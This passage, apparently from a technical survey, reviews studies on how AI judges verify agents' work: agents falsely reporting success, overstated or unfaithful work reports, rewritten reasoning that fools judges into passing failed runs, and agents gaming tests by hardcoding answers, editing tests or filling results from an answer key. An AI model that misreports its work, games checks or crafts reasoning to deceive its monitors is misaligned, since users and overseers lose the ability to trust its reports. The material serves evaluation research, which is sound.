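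In the five models that the textbook citations swayed, c fell by between 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) and 0.93 (DeepSeek). DeepSeek and the three Ministral models also became less discerning. This happened even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an extra clue to any model that could identify the real titles.

The table shows the results when the researchers told three of the models to change an answer only in response to a sound argument or an accurate fact.

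| Model and type of pressure | Prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, authority | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.07 | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, authority | Evidence only | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Ministral 3 3B, authority | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B, authority | Evidence only | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.33 | −0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, citation | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.27 | −1.85 |
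| Llama 3.3 70B, citation | Evidence only | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.25 | −1.14 |

GPT-6 Luna became much stricter, but its d′ did not clearly change. Only Llama became more discerning than it was under either the ordinary prompt or a generic warning not to simply agree, and only when users cited a source. Part of that gain may be an artifact, because d′ is hard to estimate for a model that almost always gives in.

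In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98% of verified users. So models that were easy to argue out of a correct answer still followed a clear rule when it depended on evidence the user could not write. However, the experiment covered only one kind of request.

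These rates probably don't predict how often the same models would accept an agent's bad work, since a verifier can inspect the work instead of just receiving a claim about it. Verifiers of agents' work still need to be tested on both right and wrong claims, and prompts probably still tend to change their strictness more than their discernment. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about warnings to models that judge web agents.

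*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests a task closer to review. A model approves or denies requests using a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note, which the prompt labels as unverified. In the cases it should deny, the sheet lists one required item, such as a receipt, as missing, so an unsupported claim in the note could seem to fill the gap. The study found that models can favor such claims when they arrive in a separate message.

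### Changing the report or changing the work

A low d′ doesn't show whether the agent's report caused the errors. Researchers can test this by holding the work fixed and varying the report. In the invoice case, they would show the verifier the same broken patch with no summary, with a plain summary and with a confident one. Any systematic difference in the verdicts must come from the summary.

*Gaming the Judge* measures this difference with the judgment flip rate:

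$$\text{flip rate} = P(\text{pass with altered report} \mid \text{fail with original report})$$

In that study, the altered report is a rewritten version of the agent's reasoning, with its actions and observations unchanged. The next section describes the experiment.

Models can give different verdicts on identical input, so some verdicts would flip even if nobody changed the report. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by taking the majority of three verdicts, both with and without a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the run. The harmful flip rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when the note was added, reached 40%, even though the judges could run code and query databases. That note came from outside the run, but it kept roughly half its effect when the researchers inserted it as one of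 the agent's own messages instead.

Brown and colleagues counted verdict flips in both directions. On four of five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. A test that measured only wrong acceptances would have missed the larger problem. The simple remedies they tried reduced harmful flips but also discarded some helpful corrections.

Varying the report for both right and wrong work shows whether the report affects a verifier's discernment or its strictness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. When a plain explanation came with each answer, the models accepted 87% of right answers, up from 77%, and 70% of wrong answers, up from 58%. On average, strictness (c) fell by 0.39, with no clear change in discernment (d′).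 Accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional right answers the models accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. As this account became more detailed, acceptance of correct recommendations fell from 61% to 40%, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at about 1% or less. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and c rose from 0.94 to 1.58. (The paper reverses the sign of c because it counts a rejected error as a hit.) Estimated d′ did not decline, but because the models accepted so few wrong recommendations, the estimates depend heavily on the adjustment for extreme rates. Results for two Claude Opus models barely changed, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for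 correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

The difference may come from the tasks. Chen and colleagues always showed the models the review that exposed the error and told them to verify claims against the evidence. A longer list of claimed checks gave the models more to confirm, and they often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews reduced the wrong rejections but didn't eliminate them. A general instruction to distrust reports might therefore help the judges that Cai and colleagues tested but make most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested worse.

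A flip rate of zero doesn't prove that a verifier is good either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable. The complementary test therefore keeps the report fixed and varies the work. The verifier would read "Fixed the double discount; all tests pass" once with a working patch and once with a patch that drops the second discount. If it gives both the same verdict, it has failed to tell the working patch from the faulty one.

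Researchers can score such matched pairs by subtracting the false-alarm rate on clean runs from the detection rate on faulty ones ($H - F$), as Sanayei and colleagues do in a test described later. A verifier that rejects everything scores zero. In their comparison, one verifier detected 78% of faults but also flagged 42% of clean runs, for a score of 0.36. Another detected 74% of faults and flagged only 7% of clean runs, for a score of 0.67. Unlike d′, this score can change slightly with strictness alone. In the example at the start of this section, the warning raises it from 0.50 to 0.55.

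Deliberately damaging good work also supplies the ground truth. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes damaging a correct trajectory in known ways, such as changing a value passed to a tool, removing a step or cutting the run off halfway. The labels are reliable only if the original was right and the damage matters, and artificial faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. Any fixed test set also becomes less informative once developers train an agent against the verifier, as a later section explains.

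### Stated probabilities and the costs of error

Some verifiers estimate the probability that the work is right instead of giving a verdict. A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes, so that about 80% of the patches it rates at 0.8 are right. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared pairs of answers and gave the probability that the first was better. Its probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, but the first answer was better in only 76% of those comparisons.

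One way to score such probabilities is the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines as

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a verifier gets the best expected score by stating what it actually believes. If it believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, its expected score is

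$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A rule that used the plain distance between $p$ and $y$ would reward exaggeration. With a belief of 0.7, stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42, and stating 1 would give 0.30.

A verifier can be well calibrated without being discerning. If 70% of patches are right, a verifier that gives every patch a probability of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows that the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the probabilities separate right from wrong work, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. For the useless verifier, the first two terms are zero and the score is 0.21.

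The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.153 for a model that checks claims, against 0.250 for always giving a probability of one half. But 62% of the model's logarithmic penalty came from just ten wrong answers that it gave with certainty.

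To turn a probability into a verdict, developers need a threshold, and the right one depends on the costs of the two errors. Let $C_A$ be the cost of a false acceptance and $C_R$ the cost of a false rejection. Accepting work that is right with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_A$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pC_R$. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}$$

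The threshold is 0.8 if a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad. The success report that raised a patch's probability to 0.83 in the previous section would be enough to accept the patch in the first case but not in the second.

Models may not apply such a threshold on their own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models decline to answer questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right answer hardly changed how often they declined. Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence improved the results of all ten models on the hardest set of questions. But all ten still did worse than they would have by declining every question, because they remained overconfident. For a verifier, this suggests asking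 the model for a probability, calibrating that probability on past cases and having ordinary software apply the threshold.

Whether the warning in the earlier example is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Given 1,000 patches, 700 of them right, the original verifier would accept 120 wrong ones and reject 70 right ones. With the warning, it would accept 60 wrong ones and reject 175 right ones. This is an improvement only if a false acceptance is more than 1.75 times as harmful as a false rejection. With its own tests, the verifier would accept 45 wrong patches and reject 70 right ones, which is better than both other results regardless of how harmful each error is.

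*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a detector helps only if a large enough share of the work it flags is really wrong, and that the required share depends on what action the flag triggers. Suppose a rejected patch goes back to the agent, whose second attempt repairs 10% of wrong patches and breaks 20% of right ones. Rejections then help only if more than two-thirds of the rejected patches are wrong. The original verifier meets this condition, since 180 of the 250 patches it rejects (72%) are wrong. With the warning, 240 of 415 (58%) are wrong, so the stricter verifier would leave the user with fewer working patches than no verifier.

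## Claims of success and written explanations

The false-report rates of 47% and 3% in the table of likelihood ratios come from simulated customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program checked whether the database was in the right state, and in 1,730 runs it was not.

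Advani sorted these failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message matched only the first list, which had phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and as an honest failure if it matched only the second, which had phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to process". Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous.

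| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Human labels matched the phrase lists on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The sample left out the ambiguous cases, so the real share of false successes in retail could be from about 47% to 71%, depending on how many ambiguous messages claimed success. The labels also aren't based on a separate check of each claim, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund it should have refused would count as a false success because the database is wrong. This distinction matters little for a verifier, since in both cases the agent reports success on work that is wrong.

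The rate of false success reports ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Suppose both models report success on 98% of the tasks they complete correctly. A success report from GPT-5.2 would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 and raise the probability that the work is right from 0.70 to 0.95. The same report from Qwen3-Max-Thinking would raise it only to 0.74. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that when it falsely reported success, the model had reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it did.

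The telecom result is harder to interpret. The simulated customer in that domain can independently check whether things are as claimed, and Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims. But telecom is the only domain with this feature, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

Advani also looked for false success without relying on the wording of messages. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that remained. Because of these exclusions, this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The models used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also older than the ones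 in the customer-service runs.

### Newer agents and real coding sessions

Newer models also misreport their work, even when nothing stops them from doing it properly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, sets of files to review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The researchers recorded which files' contents reached the model and counted a file as covered if the model saw even one distinctive line.

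Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these groups using a list of the files each agent had missed.

The agents falsely claimed 409 times to have read every file, and only 366 reviews covered every file. Even if the agents also made this claim in all 366, more than half of their claims were false. The claim could at most have doubled the odds that a review was complete.

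Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

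In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from everyday use. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 22.58% of these the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. These figures cover only the misreports that a developer noticed and complained about.

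Some unfaithful claims draw no complaint, so someone has to check the reports to find them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions and compared each with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. One author made these judgments and another verified them.

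### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 unfaithful claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected.

| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A total of 14 to-do items when there were 10 |
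| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

(A claim can belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Many of these claims came with real work and evidence. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes, and 225 tests had passed. However, it pushed the result to the project's main repository, while the pull request the user wanted to update tracked a contributor's copy, so the pull request did not change. A verifier that confirmed only the merge, the tests and the push would have accepted undelivered work.

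In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent told the user it should now start normally. It hung again when the user tried it. The test result was authentic, but the agent had drawn a conclusion about conditions the test did not include.

Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to correct such claims. The collection overrepresents mistakes that users could discover and agents would admit, so the shares in the table may not hold for mistakes that nobody noticed. For instance, a subtly wrong explanation of a bug is probably harder to notice than a fix that visibly fails.

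### How well judges recognize false success

Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

The metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the judge ranks the runs, so a judge can't improve its score by rating everything as suspicious.

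| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of the judges tested |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 | 0.53 |
| The run without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.56 |
| The run and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.53 |
| The run without any of the agent's messages | 0.605 | 0.54 |
| The run and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.52 |
| The run and the correct task specification | 0.632 | 0.56 |

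Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in every condition but never scored above 0.65. If the two bell curves are equally wide, its best score corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5. The last row is particularly discouraging because those judges knew exactly what the agent should have done, and the agent did not.

Advani blames confident closing language. Among failed runs, three of the judges gave those that ended in an admission suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended in a claim of success. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission is strong evidence of failure and should make a judge more certain. The closing message also can't be the whole problem, because deleting it raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56.

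Advani tested the effect of wording directly in a small experiment. GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident reports of success, and the rest of each run stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. The wording therefore misled the judges in some cases, though they still detected the failure in most.

Advani got better results with much simpler programs, classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a run and learn which of them accompany false success. On tasks absent from their training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If a reviewer could examine only the most suspicious 10% of runs, a trained classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

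This compares a trained detector with judges that had only a prompt, so it is partly evidence for the value of labeled examples. A classifier that counts words also learns vocabulary specific to its training data. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.70 or lower. The classifiers could also have exploited the labeling, because Advani identified false successes by phrases in the closing message. But a classifier without access to the closing message did nearly as well as one given only that message (0.924 against 0.934, on an easier test that included familiar tasks).

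AppWorld tests a different ability, because all its test cases are failures and the task is to tell the runs in which the agent wrote "success" from those in which it wrote "fail". The best classifier scored 0.95 and the judges at most 0.54, an even wider gap. But a judge that correctly recognized every run as a failure would have no reason to rank one group above the other and would score about 0.5. A verifier could separate the groups perfectly just by reading the status the agent wrote, so the classifier's 0.95 doesn't show that it can tell successful work from failed work.

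### Checking a report claim by claim

The judges in Advani's study are old by late 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on a narrower task. It had to find unfaithful claims in a coding agent's report, given the record of the run up to that point. In one version, the researchers asked whether it could find any. In the other, which they call FaithDetector, the model picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record and gives a verdict with evidence, guided by the types of false claim described above. FaithDetector uses only prompting, with no training.

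| | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 60% | 4% | 80.4% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% | 93.1% |

Macro-F1 combines precision (the share of a method's labels that are right) and recall (the share of each class it finds), averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims. The two error rates are more informative here. FaithDetector missed fewer unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged fewer faithful ones, so it was better at telling them apart rather than just quicker to flag claims.

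For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent never looked at the file afterward, even though the command normally creates that file.

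The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector helped. The simple request didn't include an instruction to go through every claim, and that instruction might account for much of the improvement even without the list of types. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

The published rates imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in this test were unfaithful. A verifier that rejected a whole report after finding one false statement would therefore often discard several true statements. FaithDetector avoids this by judging each claim separately, but its verdicts depend on the record being authentic and complete. They also measure only the report's accuracy, and an agent can accurately describe unfinished work.

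### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

The studies so far mostly examine reports as agents wrote them. *Gaming the Judge*, the study that measured judgment flip rates, instead took 800 runs by web agents and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in the failed ones, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged.

In one run, the user asked for a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed to select March 30 as the check-in date, but then clicked March 31. It applied the meal filters and recommended a room for the wrong dates.

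Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, noticed the mistake and failed the run. In the rewritten version, the reasoning beside the same click included false claims that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. A later passage added that both dates were now set for a three-night stay. Gemini passed this version, explaining that the agent had applied the required filters, even though the click on March 31 was still in the record.

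The researchers used five kinds of rewrite. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for imaginary problems or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfill it.

The table shows how nine judges performed with the original reasoning. The last two columns follow from the first two.

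| Judge | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84% | 8% | 2.42 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 2.37 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94% | 31% | 2.03 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 1.93 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 27% | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93% | 35% | 1.85 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 36% | 1.75 | −0.50 |
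| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 1.52 | −0.56 |

Invented progress raised false acceptance rates the most on average. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27 percentage points, from 29% to about 56%, and Pixtral's rose by about 36 points. GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL also accepted more than half of the wrong runs. The increase was only about 7.5 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Rewrites that changed only the style typically added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding reasoning had the smallest effect.

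According to the paper's abstract, manipulated reasoning can inflate false positive rates "by up to 90%", which is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose by 94% in relative terms, but by 27 percentage points in absolute terms. Relative figures can also make a fairly robust judge look like the worst one. o4-mini had the largest relative increase, 117%, but only because its false positive rate started at 6%. After the increase, it accepted 14% of the wrong runs, fewer than GPT-4o accepted with the original reasoning.

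### Why invented progress works better than confidence

A confident tone gives the judge no new information about the task, but a statement that the system has confirmed March 30 appears to settle one of the user's requirements. The judge can discover that the statement is wrong only by comparing it with the click or the screenshot. Such statements are usually true when agents describe their actions honestly, so a judge that has mostly seen honest descriptions could reasonably learn to rely on them. Similarly, the uncheckable citations in the study by Basta and colleagues swayed models more than forceful wording did.

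Poor visual perception explains only part of the result. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with text descriptions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 17.5 points.

The judges' explanations suggest they sometimes also changed the standard for success. In one run, the user wanted a list of cruises through the Suez Canal with their durations. The agent clicked around a website, found none and stopped. The original verdict was failure. The agent's rewritten reasoning presented the same clicks as a systematic search that had ruled out every possibility, and Gemini accepted the absence of cruises as a valid result.

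There are some reasons for caution about the size of these effects. The researchers instructed a capable model to deceive the judge, but most agents don't produce their reasoning that way. A later section discusses what agents learn to write under training pressure. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 runs, and the researchers had checked its judgments against one person's on 50 tasks. They also left successful runs unchanged. An agent that always exaggerates its progress would do so in those runs too, and judges might then accept more correct work as well as more incorrect work, as Cai and colleagues found with explanations of answers about images.

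### What the remedies cost

*Gaming the Judge* tested several remedies, none of which involved training the judge.

Judges were prompted to base their decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. This warning reduced the increase caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral, the increase fell only from 36 to 32 points.

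With a rubric, the judge first listed the task's key requirements and then checked the run against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. With either remedy, invented progress still raised several judges' false acceptance rates by more than 10 points.

The researchers also tried giving the judges more compute. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced the relative increase in GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from about 93% to 84% for invented progress, and from 23% to 15% for a confident tone. If the judge's starting rate was still about 29%, the improvement for invented progress is less than 3 percentage points. Majority voting removes random errors, but not errors the judge makes nearly every time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer helped more, reducing the relative increase for invented progress from about 36% to 22%.

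A judge can't be misled by agent reasoning it never sees, but judges also accepted fewer successful runs when honest reasoning was removed. The drop was up to about 13 percentage points for o4-mini. The researchers think the judges could no longer tell what some actions were for. For example, a click on an unlabeled button may make sense only if the agent explained it.

The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly change how strict judges are and don't make them better at distinguishing real from fake progress. They report that the warning or removing the reasoning could reduce the share of flipped verdicts by 30% to 40% in relative terms, while lowering recall by 10 to 20 points.

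This conclusion is plausible for warnings, but it depends on how strict the warned judge is with ordinary reasoning. With invented progress in the wrong runs and no warning, GPT-4o accepted 92% of right runs and about 56% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.2. If the warning lowered the first figure by 10 points, the second would have to drop to about 38% for d′ to stay at 1.2. Invented progress still adds 18 points under the warning, so the judge would have to accept only about 20% of wrong runs with ordinary reasoning. If it accepted 29% of them, as it did without the warning, d′ would be about 1.0, and the warning would have made the judge slightly worse at telling right runs from wrong ones.

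The conclusion may even be too generous about removing the reasoning. The researchers found that removing it lowered recall without substantially improving precision. If o4-mini's precision stayed the same while its recall fell from 80% to 67%, its false acceptance rate would have fallen from 6.4% to 5.3%, and its d′ from about 2.4 to 2.1. On honest runs, the judge would then be both stricter and less able to tell successes from failures, because it had lost useful evidence.

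The judges differ in more than strictness, however. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which the researchers describe as more robust, are both the strictest and the most discerning of the nine judges in the table. The researchers attribute this robustness to a better understanding of the visual evidence. A better model may therefore resist false explanations because of an understanding that a warning can't supply.

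A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent changed a web page to get more visitors to take a desired action, and a judge reviewed the changes. The judge was a stronger model than the agent and was prompted to demand evidence and reject by default. It accepted 40% of the changes that made results worse, whereas the agent had accepted all of them when judging its own work. But the judge also rejected 37.5% of real improvements. In one case, it approved a clean new header section that reduced the number of successful visits. Only the visitors' behavior showed whether the change had worked, so the judge could not have settled the question by reading carefully.

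### Code review and newer judges

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that, in code review, models also tend to judge the same code safer when its description calls it safe.

Ordinary reports from coding agents may have much less influence. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges reviewed patches for 100 software issues from 21 agent configurations. They saw each patch alone, with the agent's final message about it, or with the same agent's message about a different issue. Replacing the unrelated message with the real one changed the false acceptance rate by −1.2 points for a Gemini model, +0.2 for GPT-5 mini and +0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was statistically significant.

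This doesn't contradict *Gaming the Judge*, because the two experiments differ. The agents wrote these messages in the normal course of their work, and nobody rewrote them to deceive a judge. The judges could also read the patch itself, while a judge of a web agent has to infer what happened from clicks and screenshots. The unrelated message was probably as confident as the real one, so the comparison measures the effect of what the agent wrote about this patch, not the effect of a confident tone. Still, the test was randomized and used a recent model, and it suggests that developers shouldn't assume an agent's summary causes a verifier's mistakes.

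Newer judges still make many mistakes, whatever the cause. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long runs by computer-use agents and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct runs accepted and the share of incorrect runs rejected. GPT-5.5 reached 68.6% with a direct prompt and 80.9% inside Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.0% inside Claude Code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the result even though the agent had sent the requested message to the wrong channel. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected correct work because it judged a file to be in the wrong folder.

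A judge that checks the facts may still let someone's claim determine how it interprets them. Brown and colleagues describe a judge that was falsely told in a note that an expert had found an agent's file sorting unsuccessful. The judge inspected the files and confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 correctly, which it had also confirmed when judging the same run without the note. But it then adopted an interpretation of the task that it called "debatable" and ruled that the agent hadn't met the requirement.

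A judge can also examine an agent's actions closely but neglect what the agent tells the user. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct customer-service runs, made a single change to each, and asked an older, fairly small model, Qwen2.5 14B, to check every step. The model caught all the faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi kept the actions the same and added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model always flagged one of these promises, but it flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

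## Tests and logs produced by the agent

A test result looks like firmer evidence than a summary, because code either passes a test or fails it, however confident the agent is. But coding agents often write the tests, run them and report the results themselves. A reported pass can accompany broken work in four ways:

- The code handles only the inputs in the tests.
- The agent changed the tests.
- The agent's tests contain the same misunderstanding as its code.
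- The agent reported a result without running anything.

### Four ways a passing test can mislead

Suppose the invoicing program should apply discounts one after another, so that discounts of 10% and 20% reduce a $100 invoice to $90 and then to $72. The coding agent can see three tests and submits this function:

```python
def total(price, discounts):
    if discounts == [10, 20]:
        return price * 0.72
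    return price * (1 - discounts[0] / 100)
```

| Price and discounts | Correct total | Function's result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, 10% | $90 | $90 | Visible |
| $100, 10% and 20% | $72 | $72 | Visible |
| $200, 10% and 20% | $144 | $144 | Visible |
| $100, 10% and 30% | $63 | $90 | New |

The function passes every visible test but still has the original bug, since it ignores the second discount unless the pair is 10 and 20. One new input reveals this. Real shortcuts can be less obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes programs that solve small inputs by trying every possibility and return a fixed answer for large ones. The risk is greatest when the agent can run the grader's checks while it works. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score then doesn't show that the agent built what the user wanted.

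An agent can also change a test's expected answer, skip a failing test or alter the script that runs the tests. The resulting log is authentic, but it records a pass on a different test. A verifier with its own copy of the original tests can detect the change, but it shouldn't treat every change as proof of bad work. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini CLI several times deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up temporary files.

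Even an honest agent can write a test that passes on wrong code, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the agent mistakenly believes that discounts of 10% and 20% add up to 30%. For a $100 item, it writes code that returns $70, writes a test that expects $70 and truthfully reports a pass. Testing more inputs won't help if the agent also works out the expected answers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out more generally that a test needs both an input and a judgment of whether the output is correct, and that a model can get the judgment wrong.

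The agent's tests may also omit cases the agent didn't think of. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a large program, meant to build other software, that passed all its agent-written tests. But at first it could build little more than a simple C program, and fixing the gaps took about another week.

The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarizes a study by Zhi Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about equally often on tasks they solved and tasks they failed. Many of these tests only displayed values for the agent to read, without checking them against a requirement. Prompting agents to write more or fewer tests didn't significantly change the outcome. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found a similar mix of strong and weak checks in tests written by agents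 and by people, although the agents' tests were more likely to give varying results from run to run.

Finally, an agent can report results from a run that never happened. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to run a small math model on a set of problems and report its accuracy. The agent filled in the results file from the answer key without running the model. Reading the code more carefully may not expose this, because the code itself could be correct. The verifier needs independent evidence that the run took place.

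### Cheating in real evaluation runs

In late 2025 CAISI, the center within NIST that evaluates AI models, reported cheating it had found in logs it had collected for other purposes. It used an AI tool to search the logs. People confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported, but the tool may have missed others.

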